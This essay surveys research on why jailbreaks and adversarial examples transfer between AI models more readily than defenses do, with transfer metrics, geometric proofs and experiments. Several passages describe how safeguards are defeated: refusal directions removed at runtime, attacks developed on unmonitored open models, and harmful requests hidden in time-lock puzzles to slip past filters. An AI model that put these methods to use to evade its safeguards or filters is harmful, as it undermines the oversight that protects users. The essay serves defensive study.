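# Why attacks generalize across AI models more readily than defenses do

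## What it means for an attack or a defense to generalize

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on AI models and defenses against them. Its researchers have known for at least a decade that an input that makes one model fail often makes others fail too, including ones the attacker has never seen. Defenses seem to generalize less well, and a safeguard that works on one model often needs rebuilding for the next. Whether that difference is real, and whether it is inevitable, depends a good deal on what it means for an attack or a defense to work on another model.

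### How a language model comes to refuse

A large language model at first refuses almost nothing. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, so it can continue a text in nearly any direction, including harmful ones. Developers then turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example conversations that contain good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Safety fine-tuning uses the same methods, with examples and preferences in which the right response to a harmful request is to decline.

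None of this reliably deletes what the model learned in pretraining. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that attackers can later target the fine-tuning itself to recover the capabilities it was supposed to curb. Refusal partly corresponds to a direction in the model's representations (the lists of numbers it uses to encode an input), and researchers can add or remove that direction while the model runs.

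Many developers also add guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen the main model's prompts, answers or both. A harmful request may therefore have to get past a guard that checks the prompt, the main model's own refusal, and another guard that checks the answer.

### The attacks, and how researchers score them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The standard example is an image of a stop sign with a faint pattern of noise added, which a person still sees as a stop sign but a classifier labels "speed limit". An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to meet a stricter test because the model must output a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

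A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help its safety training taught it to refuse. It does not have to be subtle, because the attacker is the user and nobody else needs to be fooled. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as hostile instructions inside external data, such as an email, a document or a code repository, that manipulate an AI agent into doing what the attacker wants. The attack works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

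The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wants. This is easy to count for an image classifier, because the label is either right or wrong. For a language model, an automated judge usually decides what counts as harmful help. The crudest judges search the answer for stock refusal phrases and count any answer without one as a success, even if it rambles and doesn't help the attacker. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) object that such judges ignore whether the answer contains any relevant harmful information. They use a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 for being both harmful and useful.

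Chance also complicates the scoring, because a language model can refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. Angell and colleagues therefore collect ten answers to each prompt. They call the mean score the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. A prompt that draws nine refusals and one fully harmful answer has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1, so two researchers with the same data could describe it as weak or highly effective, depending on which score they use.

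### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. The attacker can therefore calculate which small changes to an input would push the output furthest in the wrong direction, and repeat this until the model fails. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the model and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defense is in use and designs the attack to get around it.

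An attacker who faces a closed model has two main options: query it many times and use the replies to improve the attack, or develop the attack on a different model, the source, and then try it on the target. Under the definitions in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the second kind of attack sends no queries to the target during development. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the finished input also goes into the target without any adjustment. An attacker who sees even a few of the target's replies can start fitting the attack to it, and a high success rate would then no longer show that the original attack generalized.

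### Transfer and the transfer matrix

Transfer from a source model *i* to a target model *j* is the share of inputs that succeed on *i* and also succeed on *j*. If *P* inputs succeed on the source, and *Q* of those also succeed on the target, then

T(i → j) = Q / P

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls this ratio the "fooling rate". It is the conditional probability that an input succeeds on *j*, given that it succeeded on *i*.

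Suppose an attacker makes 200 inputs on model *i*, 80 of them succeed there, and 60 of those 80 also succeed on model *j*. The transfer rate is 60/80, or 75%. Dividing by all 200 inputs would give 30% instead. If a better method makes 160 of the 200 inputs succeed on *i*, and 120 of those also succeed on *j*, the second measure doubles to 60%, although the share of working attacks that transfer is still 75%. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) prefers the first, conditional measure because the second mixes transfer with the accuracy of the two models and the quality of the attack on the source model.

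A high transfer rate can be misleading if the target would have answered most of the harmful requests anyway, because nearly any jailbreak will then appear to transfer to it. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) guard against the equivalent problem for classifiers in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. Their formal definition counts an input only if the attacker's change alters the target's answer. Researchers testing jailbreaks can take a similar precaution by also sending the target the plain request.

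With several models, researchers arrange the results as a transfer matrix. The numbers in this one are invented:

| Attack developed on ↓ / tried on → | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 63% | 45% |
| Model B | 72% | 88% | 40% |
| Model C | 80% | 76% | 85% |

Each row shows how well attacks from one source work on each target, and each column shows how vulnerable one target is to each source. Attacks from C work well on every target, while C resists most attacks from A and B. Transfer is therefore asymmetric, at 45% from A to C and 80% from C to A. The six off-diagonal cells average 63%, which hides these differences.

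The diagonal shows how often attacks succeed on the model they were made for. Under the strict formula, it would be 100% by construction. In practice, researchers run the inputs made for model *i* on every model, including *i*, and report the success rates. The diagonal can then fall below 100% because some inputs never worked on *i* and, with language models, some that worked once fail on the second try.

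The number of inputs in each row also matters. If C is hard to break, its row may contain only the few attacks that were good enough to break it. Their success on other models may reflect that selection more than any special property of C.

### Three things people call universal

Some attacks are universal, meaning that they work across many inputs to the same model. A single pattern of noise can make an image classifier mislabel most pictures it is added to, and a single piece of text can make a language model comply with many different harmful requests. Such an attack can still fail on every other model.

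Other attacks are universal across models, meaning that one input succeeds on many models, perhaps for only one request. Vassilev and colleagues sensibly reserve "universal" for attacks that work across requests and call those that work across models "transferable", but usage varies. Dziemian and colleagues, for example, call a group of nearly identical attack texts universal when it works across both models and scenarios.

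Other methods work on any model but must be rerun for each one. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) presents a general method of this kind for detecting concepts such as harmfulness inside a language model and steering the model toward or away from them. The method records the model's internal activations on a set of labeled prompts and learns from them which directions correspond to the concept at each layer. For a new model, the whole procedure is repeated with that model's own activations. The procedure therefore generalizes, but the directions learned from the old model are not reused.

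All of these are achievements, but they are different achievements, and evidence for one says rather little about the others.

### The same distinctions for defenses

A defense can also be an object that somebody moves unchanged. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, give this a formal definition. Take a development model *d* and choose the defense that lowers its attack success rate the most. Put that same defense on a target model *t*. The benefit is

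Δ(d, t) = (attack success rate on t with no defense) − (attack success rate on t with the defense chosen for d)

For a defense, the object might be a safety instruction at the start of every conversation, or an example of a refusal for the model to imitate. The formula also needs a measure of ordinary usefulness, because a defense that made every model decline every request would transfer perfectly but leave the models useless.

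A defense can instead be a training recipe. In adversarial training, the classic example, developers generate adversarial examples during training, label them with the correct answers, and train the model on them. Safety fine-tuning is also a recipe, and it gives each model new parameters that usually can't be sensibly transferred to a different model.

A wrapper is a defense that can be added to any model without changing the model itself. Guard models are one example, and randomized smoothing is another. Smoothing makes many noisy copies of an input, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. For some inputs, this comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the result. Wrappers are portable by design, but how well they protect can vary between models. For example, the number of inputs covered by the smoothing guarantee depends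 on the classifier.

Part of the apparent gap between attacks and defenses comes from the formats they use. A jailbreak is text, which every language model can read. Many defenses operate on a model's parameters or activations, which have no format common to all models. A classifier that reads model A's activations may not run on model B, because B's activation vectors can have a different length. An attack that edits activations has the same problem.

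### An invented example

Keep models A, B and C from the matrix above. Suppose that a fixed set of assorted jailbreaks succeeds 80% of the time against each of them when undefended. A defender tunes a short safety instruction on each model in turn and tries every instruction on all three. The table shows how many percentage points each one takes off the attack success rate:

| Defense tuned on ↓ / tried on → | Model A | Model B | Model C |
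|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 12 | 9 |
| Model B | 15 | 57 | 10 |
| Model C | 11 | 14 | 58 |

In the first rows of the two tables, the attacks developed on A succeed 90% of the time on A, 63% on B and 45% on C, so they keep 70% of their effect on B and 50% on C. The defense tuned on A gives a benefit of 60 points on A, 12 on B and 9 on C, so it keeps only 20% of its effect on B and 15% on C.

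The asymmetry disappears on the diagonals, where attacker and defender each start afresh on every model. The attacker gets 90%, 88% and 85%, and the defender gets 60, 57 and 58 points. Neither recipe loses more than about 6% of its effect on A when it is applied to another model.

The models were the same in both comparisons. A defense rebuilt for a new model should be compared with an attack rerun on that model. Comparing it with an attack moved over unchanged does not show that only the attack generalizes.

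Which comparison matters in practice depends on who needs to transfer an attack or defense. An attacker facing a closed model cannot run a white-box search on it, so transferring an attack from another model may be the best option. The defender owns the model and can run the recipe again. Poor transfer of defenses still matters, because rerunning the recipe costs money and there are many systems to defend. Helm and colleagues point out that new weights, a new system prompt or a new context each require another round of evaluation and tuning.

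An attacker needs only one prompt that works, while a defender has to block a wide range of them, so a defense has to transfer much more reliably than an attack to be useful. If each of 100 attacks has a 5% chance of working on a new model, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one will work is more than 99%. The defender would block 95% of these attacks on average and still almost certainly be breached.

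### A weak claim and a strong claim

The weak form of the claim is that the attacks people have built so far transfer better than the defenses. This could stop being true next year. The best evidence would be a pair of matrices like the invented ones, but for the same real models, with objects compared to objects and a check that the defended models remain useful. Attack matrices are common, but Helm and colleagues write that nobody had systematically studied whether jailbreak defenses transfer. Some of the confidence in the weak form may therefore have no measurements behind it. Defenses that transferred well would count against the weak form, as would attacks that stopped transferring to newer models.

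The strong form of the claim is that protection is inherently less universal than failure, however people build and train their models. Failed defenses, however many, cannot establish this, because they have more ordinary explanations. Developers may have had little reason to make defenses portable when they could rerun the same recipe on each model, or the models may share weaknesses because they share training data. Supporting the strong form would require a mathematical argument that covers all defenses of some broad class, or a mechanism that forces models to fail alike but allows the defenses that work to differ between models. The strong form is also much easier to refute, since it would take only one kind of defense that transferred as well as the attacks it faced, with a tolerable loss of usefulness.

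## Mathematical arguments about what can transfer

The strong form of the claim needs a reason why attacks would transfer between models when defenses don't, and one candidate comes from geometry. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that transfer depends on whether the attacker changes the input or a model's representation of it. Changes to the input, such as rewording a prompt, can transfer because every model receives the same words, while changes to the representation usually can't because each model encodes inputs in its own way.

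### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta and colleagues prove this for a very simple pair of networks. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x), which is a list of H numbers. It then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A positive score might mean "cat" and a negative one "dog". The second network encodes every input differently, using an invertible matrix Q (one whose effect another matrix, Q⁻¹, undoes), and its weights differ to match:

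φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

When the second network computes its score, Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · φ(x). The two networks produce the same score for every input, although the numbers inside them are different.

Suppose an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ. The two networks give the same output on every input, including x + δ, so the attack does the same damage to both.

Suppose instead that the attacker leaves the input alone and adds δ to the representation. The first network's score changes by w · δ, and the second's by w̃ · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). The damage is the same only if

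w · (Qδ) = w · δ

Gupta and colleagues also write the condition as wᵀQ = wᵀ. This form is stricter because it makes every δ transfer, while a single attack needs the equation to hold only for its own δ.

For example, suppose the first network has weights w = (1, 0) and encodes a picture of a cat as (2, 5), for a score of 2. If Q is a quarter turn, the second network encodes the same picture as (5, −2) with weights (0, −1), and its score is also 2. An attacker then adds (−3, 0) to both representations. The first network's representation becomes (−1, 5), so its score falls to −1 and it classifies the picture as a dog. The second network's becomes (2, −2), and its score is still 2 because the attacker changed only the first number, which has zero weight in that network.

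The half of the proof about inputs is easy because it assumes that the networks agree on every input, including adversarial examples. Real networks agree mostly on ordinary inputs, and adversarial examples are the kind of input on which two equally accurate networks might disagree. Gupta and colleagues expect agreement there too, arguing that networks trained on similar data for similar goals learn similar functions. That is plausible, but only experiments can show it.

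### How much survives a random rotation

Few matrices satisfy the condition exactly, so it helps to know how close a typical one comes. Gupta and colleagues take Q to be a random rotation or reflection, independent of both w and δ, and limit the length of δ. The most damaging attack on the first network then points straight along w. They define the transfer ratio R as the damage to the target divided by the damage to the source:

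R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

Here θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. A ratio of 1 means the attack keeps its full effect, 0 means it does nothing, and a negative ratio means it pushes the target away from the mistake the attacker wanted.

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. R therefore averages zero, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2/(πH)). Many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have H = 4096, which gives an average size of about 0.012. An attack that lowers the source's score by 100 points would typically change the target's score by about 1.2 points, and half the time it would raise the target's score instead of lowering it.

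The chance of a large transfer falls exponentially with H. The probability that |R| is at least t is at most 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2), so with H = 4096, the chance that at least a tenth of the damage carries over is below three in a billion. The average harm falls much more slowly, and halving it takes four times as many dimensions. Gupta and colleagues describe the harm as falling exponentially with H, but that is true only of the chance of a large transfer.

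All these figures depend on the rotation being random. If Q hardly changes anything, as expected for two lightly fine-tuned copies of the same model, R stays close to 1. Gupta and colleagues also concede that real networks differ by more than rotations.

### Tests on real models

Their first experiment used ten ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. The classifiers differed only in their random seed, and all reached about 95% accuracy. The researchers took 20 images from one category and searched for a single change that would make one classifier, the source, put them in another category chosen in advance. Changes to the pixels worked about as often on the other classifiers as on the source, or slightly less often, while changes to the representations worked on the source but much less often on the others.

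The exception was the first layer, where changes occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks have not yet diverged much at that point. Larger changes made attacks stronger on the source classifier but did not help them transfer, and neither did developing an attack on as many as seven classifiers at once. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a 2026 version of the paper, reports that representation attacks also failed to transfer between classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

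For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors that enter the model where the vectors for words normally go and need not match any real words. They developed soft prompts on eight source models and tried each one on the other models whose vectors had the same length. Hardly any made a target model's answers more harmful. This evidence is somewhat weak, because the same procedure could work well on a source model with one random seed and poorly with another. But even the soft prompts that worked on their source model transferred no better than the rest.

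They then tested text attacks on 16 vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They developed each attack on two source models and tested it on the other 14, using no images. A single attack's success rate could range from 0 to 100% depending on the target, and it tended to be highest on models built around the same language model as the source. Sharing an input format evidently makes transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it. Internal similarity seems to matter for text as well, as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports for 33 jailbreaks on 20 models.

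The theory also implies that representation attacks should transfer between models whose internal coordinates line up. To test this, Gupta and colleagues made 13 versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama model by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving copies along the way. Soft prompts now transferred consistently, and many worked as well on the target model as on the source. The cosine similarity between two models' vectors for the same text was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for models that different developers had trained independently.

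A second measure, centered kernel alignment, compares how two models arrange a whole set of inputs and ignores any rotation between them. Some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99. Scores on this measure were generally high, so this is only weak evidence that the models had similar representations in rotated coordinates. If they do, anyone who learned the rotation from examples could translate an attack or a defense from one model to the other, which is the idea behind learned maps between models.

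### The image jailbreaks that failed to transfer

The theory began as an explanation for why image jailbreaks failed to transfer between vision-language models. There was good reason to expect them to transfer, because text jailbreaks transfer between language models and adversarial images transfer between classifiers. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested this on more than 40 models. An image developed on one model always jailbroke that model but did little or nothing to the others, even those with the same vision component or language model. An image developed on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none outside the group.

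Schaeffer and colleagues got some transfer, but only between very similar models. Four of their models started from identical parameters and differed in whether they had received additional training data. An image developed on the first raised the judge's score for harmful help on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the source. Further training weakened the effect. A copy of the source that had gone through its training data three times instead of once scored about 40% with the image and about 30% without any attack. Developing an image on eight models very similar to the target raised success almost to the maximum, except when the target's training had two stages instead of one. Schaeffer and colleagues are careful not to claim that no transferable image jailbreaks exist.

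In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) found much the same with Chameleon, a family of Meta models that convert images into tokens and process them together with text. Their best images jailbroke the 7-billion-parameter version on 72.5% of test requests and the 30-billion-parameter version on none. On LLaVA-1.6, an unrelated model, images raised the attack success rate by 1.2 percentage points, while a text attack from the same source raised it by 32.5.

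Two things complicate this comparison. The larger Chameleon may simply be hard to attack, since it refused 98.8% of plain harmful requests and text attacks never exceeded a 6.3% success rate on it either. The researchers also used a substitute for Chameleon's image tokenizer while developing the images. With the original tokenizer restored, images of the most successful type stopped working even on the source model. Another type still succeeded 47.5% of the time on the source model but failed to transfer, so it provides better evidence that the attacks don't transfer.

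Gupta and colleagues attribute the failures to how developers build most vision-language models. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts these into vectors that an existing language model can process. Each vision-language model has its own projector, so a change to the image acts like a change to that particular model's representations once it reaches the language model. When the researchers compared models just after the projector, no pair had similar representations of the same images. When they bypassed the projector and developed attacks on the vectors that enter the language model, the attacks did transfer. Chameleon has no projector, so the explanation is a conjecture in its case.

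This explanation is a little convenient, because an image is plainly an input, and every vision-language model receives the same pixels. If researchers can reclassify an input as a representation after an attack on it fails, they can't learn much from the failure. The similarity measurements help because researchers could take them first and predict which attacks will transfer. Since the failures of 2024, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) have developed image jailbreaks on a single model that also worked on models from other families (*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*).

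### What this implies for defenses

Gupta and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer, so any conclusion about defenses is an inference. However, the algebra does not depend on what δ is for. If the score measures how strongly a model tends to refuse, a defender can raise it by adding δ to the representation. When δ raises the source model's score by 10 points, adding it to a second model with randomly rotated coordinates and H = 4096 typically shifts that model's score by only about 0.12 points. Half the time the shift makes the second model refuse less, and the average benefit is zero.

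Defenses stored in a model's weights have the same problem. If safety fine-tuning changes the weights from w to w + v, the source's score rises by v · φ(x). Copying v into the second network raises its score by v · Q⁻¹φ(x) instead, because v was learned for φ(x) but is applied to Q⁻¹φ(x). A defense in weights or activations is therefore specific to one model's coordinates, while a prompt is in a space that all language models share.

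Defenders can also use the shared space. A safety instruction at the start of a conversation is text, so it would transfer perfectly between Gupta and colleagues' two identical networks, just as a text jailbreak would. Guard models are portable for a similar reason. Their activations are as specific to the model as any other model's, but they take in text and output a verdict.

The theory therefore concerns where an intervention is applied, not whether it is an attack or a defense. Attacks look universal if we compare a text jailbreak with a steering defense, but defenses do if we compare a safety instruction with a soft prompt. The first comparison is more common because outsiders can usually reach only a model's input, while developers can reach its weights and put much of their protection there. This pattern reflects what people have chosen to build, so it supports the weak form of the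 claim but does little to support the strong form.

### One success against none

A text-level defense still has a harder job than a text-level attack, because a single success is enough for the attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defense stops 99.5% of attempts, so that p = 0.5%, and an attacker makes 200 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore gets through about 63% of the time. To bring that down to 1%, the defender would have to cut p a hundredfold, to about 0.005%.

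A jailbreak is still usable if its success rate drops from 90% to 45% on a new model, but a defense that goes from stopping 99.5% of attempts to stopping half is close to useless against anyone who will try a few times.

Real attempts are not independent, though. Many jailbreaks exploit the same weakness, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Success can also cluster strongly by target, as with the text attacks that scored 0% on one vision-language model and 100% on another. In the extreme case, every attack works on one system in 200 and none works on the rest. An average attempt still succeeds 0.5% of the time, but 200 attempts on a randomly chosen system are no more likely to produce a success than one attempt is. When successes cluster like this, the formula overstates the attacker's chance of success. The formula can also understate that chance, because an attacker who learns from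 failures is more likely to succeed on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

The formula also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and a separate 2% chance of getting the attacker permanently banned. The attacker then succeeds before being banned only about one time in five, however many attempts they planned. Transfer is valuable to attackers partly because they can fail thousands of times on an open model that nobody is monitoring, then try only the best result on the real target.

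### Limits on alignment and on filtering

The counting argument takes it for granted that there is something for the attacker to find. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions there always is. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

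They also suppose that every sentence has a behavior score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). Their main theorem needs the following:

- The ill-behaved part has some weight, so α is greater than zero, though it can be tiny.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it has to stay above some β for each new sentence, however much text from the ill-behaved part came before.
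- The ill-behaved part has an average score of γ or lower, with γ below zero, whatever the prompt.

Under these assumptions, for any margin ε, some prompt pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof works like updating a belief. The ill-behaved part starts with only weight α. Each sentence more typical of that part than of the rest increases its weight, and after enough such sentences it dominates what the model writes next.

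The logarithms in the formula put defenders at a disadvantage. Wolf and colleagues' experiments with Llama models suggest values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With log(1/α) = 20, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2.4, so three sentences are enough even though α is only about two in a billion. Training that made the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence.

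Other precautions also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs, but they don't prevent the attack. If a fixed safety prompt comes first, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the safety prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies shift weight back toward the well-behaved part, so the attacker needs more text in total. Sampling many answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only the logarithm of the number of samples, divided by β, to the required length. Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in a model trained with human feedback than in one with pretraining alone. They conjecture that such training makes bad behavior rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt.

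The theorem does not apply if training removes the behavior completely, so that α = 0, or if the attacker can't enter a long enough prompt. It covers a model with fixed weights that the attacker can influence only through text, so it does not rule out defenses that add a separate guard or steer the model while it runs. The experiments tested fairly mild behaviors, such as disagreeableness, and used a separately fine-tuned model in place of the ill-behaved part, since nobody can extract the real one.

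The theorem shows that every model has some prompt that breaks it, but that prompt is drawn from the model's own ill-behaved part. A second model may have a different ill-behaved part and need a different prompt, so the theorem does not imply that any single prompt breaks every model.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters, separate from the model, that read a prompt and either pass it on or reject it. For any source of varied, innocent prompts, the main theorem shows how to construct a language model and a matching source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

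The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The attacker puts the harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the seemingly random word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The specially built model has time to solve the puzzle and then follows the request, but a faster filter doesn't have time to solve it, so it can't distinguish the prompt from any other. The result assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers would accept.

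Ball and colleagues extend this. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even much slower filters fail if the model and the attacker share a secret key or the model has a public key. Filters that rewrite prompts can also fail. For filters on answers, Ball and colleagues show that any model has a counterpart whose answers are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's answers, even if the filter runs longer than the model. They conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model.

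That goes further than the theorems, which establish only that some models defeat all such filters. Ball and colleagues call the behavior of the models they construct contrived, but they argue that contrived attacks in cryptography have a history of turning into real ones, and that a developer who can't inspect a model can't rule out such behavior. This is a fair warning about untrusted models, but it does not show that filters must fail on the models people actually use. The main theorem also does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model.

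This is still the kind of argument that the strong form of the claim requires, because it covers a whole class of defenses at once. But it doesn't address whether one attack can work on many models, and the attack in the proof would probably transfer very badly. The attack depends on the target model being able to decode the hidden request, and a model without that ability would give a harmless answer to what looks like a harmless prompt.

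### A bound that works in both directions

There is also a mathematical argument that protection should transfer whenever attacks do. It comes from Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, who studied models that accept both text and speech. They wanted to know whether a text jailbreak still works when a speech synthesizer reads it aloud. Suppose that the text and spoken versions of a set of prompts produce similar representations inside the model, with a KL divergence of at most D. Then the probabilities of an unsafe answer satisfy

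|P(unsafe | audio) − P(unsafe | text)| ≤ √(D/2)

In the proof, each representation leads to an unsafe answer with some probability between 0 and 1, so the average of that probability can't differ between two distributions by more than their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(D/2).

If a text attack succeeds with probability τ, its spoken version therefore succeeds with probability at least τ − √(D/2). This is the curse in the paper's title, because making the model understand speech as well as text also makes it vulnerable to spoken versions of text attacks. But the inequality also gives an upper limit, which Chen and colleagues state in an appendix. If text attacks succeed with probability at most ε, their spoken versions succeed with probability at most ε + √(D/2). With D = 0.02, the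 margin is 0.1, so a text attack that succeeds 80% of the time succeeds at least 70% of the time when spoken, and a defense that limits text attacks to a 5% success rate limits their spoken versions to at most 15%.

Once D reaches 2, the margin is 1 and the bound no longer limits the gap. Chen and colleagues estimated divergences both below and above 2. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the divergence for one family of jailbreaks was 0.02, and the average harmfulness score was 0.84 in text and 0.75 in speech, a gap of 0.09 where the bound permits 0.1. On InteractiveOmni, the divergence for the same family was 3.40, and the score fell from 0.83 in text to 0.35 in speech.

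Chen and colleagues compare two input channels of one model, so applying the bound to two models is again an inference. It is mathematically valid because Pinsker's inequality holds for any two distributions, including two models' answers to the same prompt. For separately trained models, the bound will usually rule nothing out, since the divergence adds up over the answer. An average of 0.05 per token comes to 10 over 200 tokens. The bound could still be useful for closely related models. If two models respond to a prompt in nearly the same way, either both are fairly safe on it or neither is.

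Two things limit how much a defender can rely on this result. First, a defense that changes the source's weights also moves the source's answers away from the target's, which increases D and weakens the bound that was supposed to show that the protection transfers. A safety instruction placed in front of both models' prompts need not have that effect. Second, the counting argument still applies, because a defense transfers only if the two models are similar on every prompt an attacker might try, while an attack needs similarity on only one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a version of this second limit, noting that their defense result does not cover attacks that manipulate the sound itself, which may break the similarity between speech and text.

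Rando and colleagues found some evidence that a defense can survive even that sort of attack. Using only text data, they trained the Chameleon model with Circuit Breakers, a defense that changes a model's representations to interrupt harmful answers. They then developed new image jailbreaks directly against the protected model. These succeeded between 0% and 4% of the time, compared with about 70% on the unprotected model, so protection learned from text also worked against image attacks. However, the defense often made the model unusable and filled its answers with gibberish.

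## Experiments on image classifiers

The earlier argument that attacks on inputs transfer relies on the assumption that separately trained networks agree on adversarial examples as well as on ordinary inputs. Researchers have tested this assumption on image classifiers since 2013. Whether it holds depends heavily on how much the attacker changes the image.

### The first transfer studies

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the name "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained small networks on each. For each network, they looked for the smallest changes to the images that made it misread digits. Networks trained on the other half misread 5% to 8% of the changed images, compared with 2% to 3% of images with random noise of the same size.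 When the researchers enlarged the changes by about two-thirds, the rate rose to between 22% and 50%, while random noise still fooled the networks less than 3% of the time. The two halves had no images in common, so the networks could not have learned their shared mistakes by memorizing the same pictures.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that the cause was simple arithmetic. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in an image. If an image has n numbers, the weights have an average size of m, and an attacker shifts every number by ε in the most harmful direction, the score changes by

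ε × m × n

Suppose a linear classifier scores an image by multiplying each of its 150,000 numbers by a weight and adding the results, and the weights average 0.01 in size. If an attack shifts every number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 15, but a person would hardly notice the change to the image. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same attack to work. The attack only has to point in roughly the same direction as a network's weights, and networks that have learned the same task well should have similar weights.

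To test whether linearity explains transfer, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep network and showed the resulting images to a shallow linear classifier. When both models misread a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing among the nine wrong digits. For a much less linear kind of network, the figure was 54.3%. Linearity therefore explains a good part of transfer, though the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't explain all of it.

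In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested larger models and a larger image collection. Untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, transferred readily. Targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label, rarely produced that label on another model when made with the methods of the time. Developing an attack on several models at once helped with both kinds. Targeted attacks probably transfer less well because they have to land in the region for one particular label, and that region must be in roughly the same place in both models. An untargeted attack only has to cross any of the second model's decision boundaries, the dividing lines between one label and another.

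Attacks do transfer between ordinary image classifiers, but their reputation for doing so rests partly on tests that allow large changes to the image and count any wrong label as a success. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, developed attacks on one ordinary classifier and tried them on three others with different architectures. When each number in the image could change by up to 16/255 of its range, the best of seven attack methods caused some wrong label 71.9% of the time and the chosen label 11.7% of the time. With a limit of 4/255, these rates fell to 14.3% and 0.3%. A standard attack not designed to transfer caused a wrong label only 6.2% of the time, even at the 16/255 limit.

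### Substitute models

An attack is more likely to transfer if the attacker makes the source model resemble the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a substitute model to imitate a target's answers and developed their attacks on the substitute. The attacker has to query the target but sees only its labels. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the attack images, and classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% after only 800 queries each. Even a substitute that classified just 67% of ordinary digits correctly produced attacks that fooled MetaMind's classifier 78.72% of the time.

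These were easy targets by today's standards. The researchers had trained the classifiers themselves on MNIST digits, using the companies' services, and they allowed each pixel to change by up to 30% of its range.

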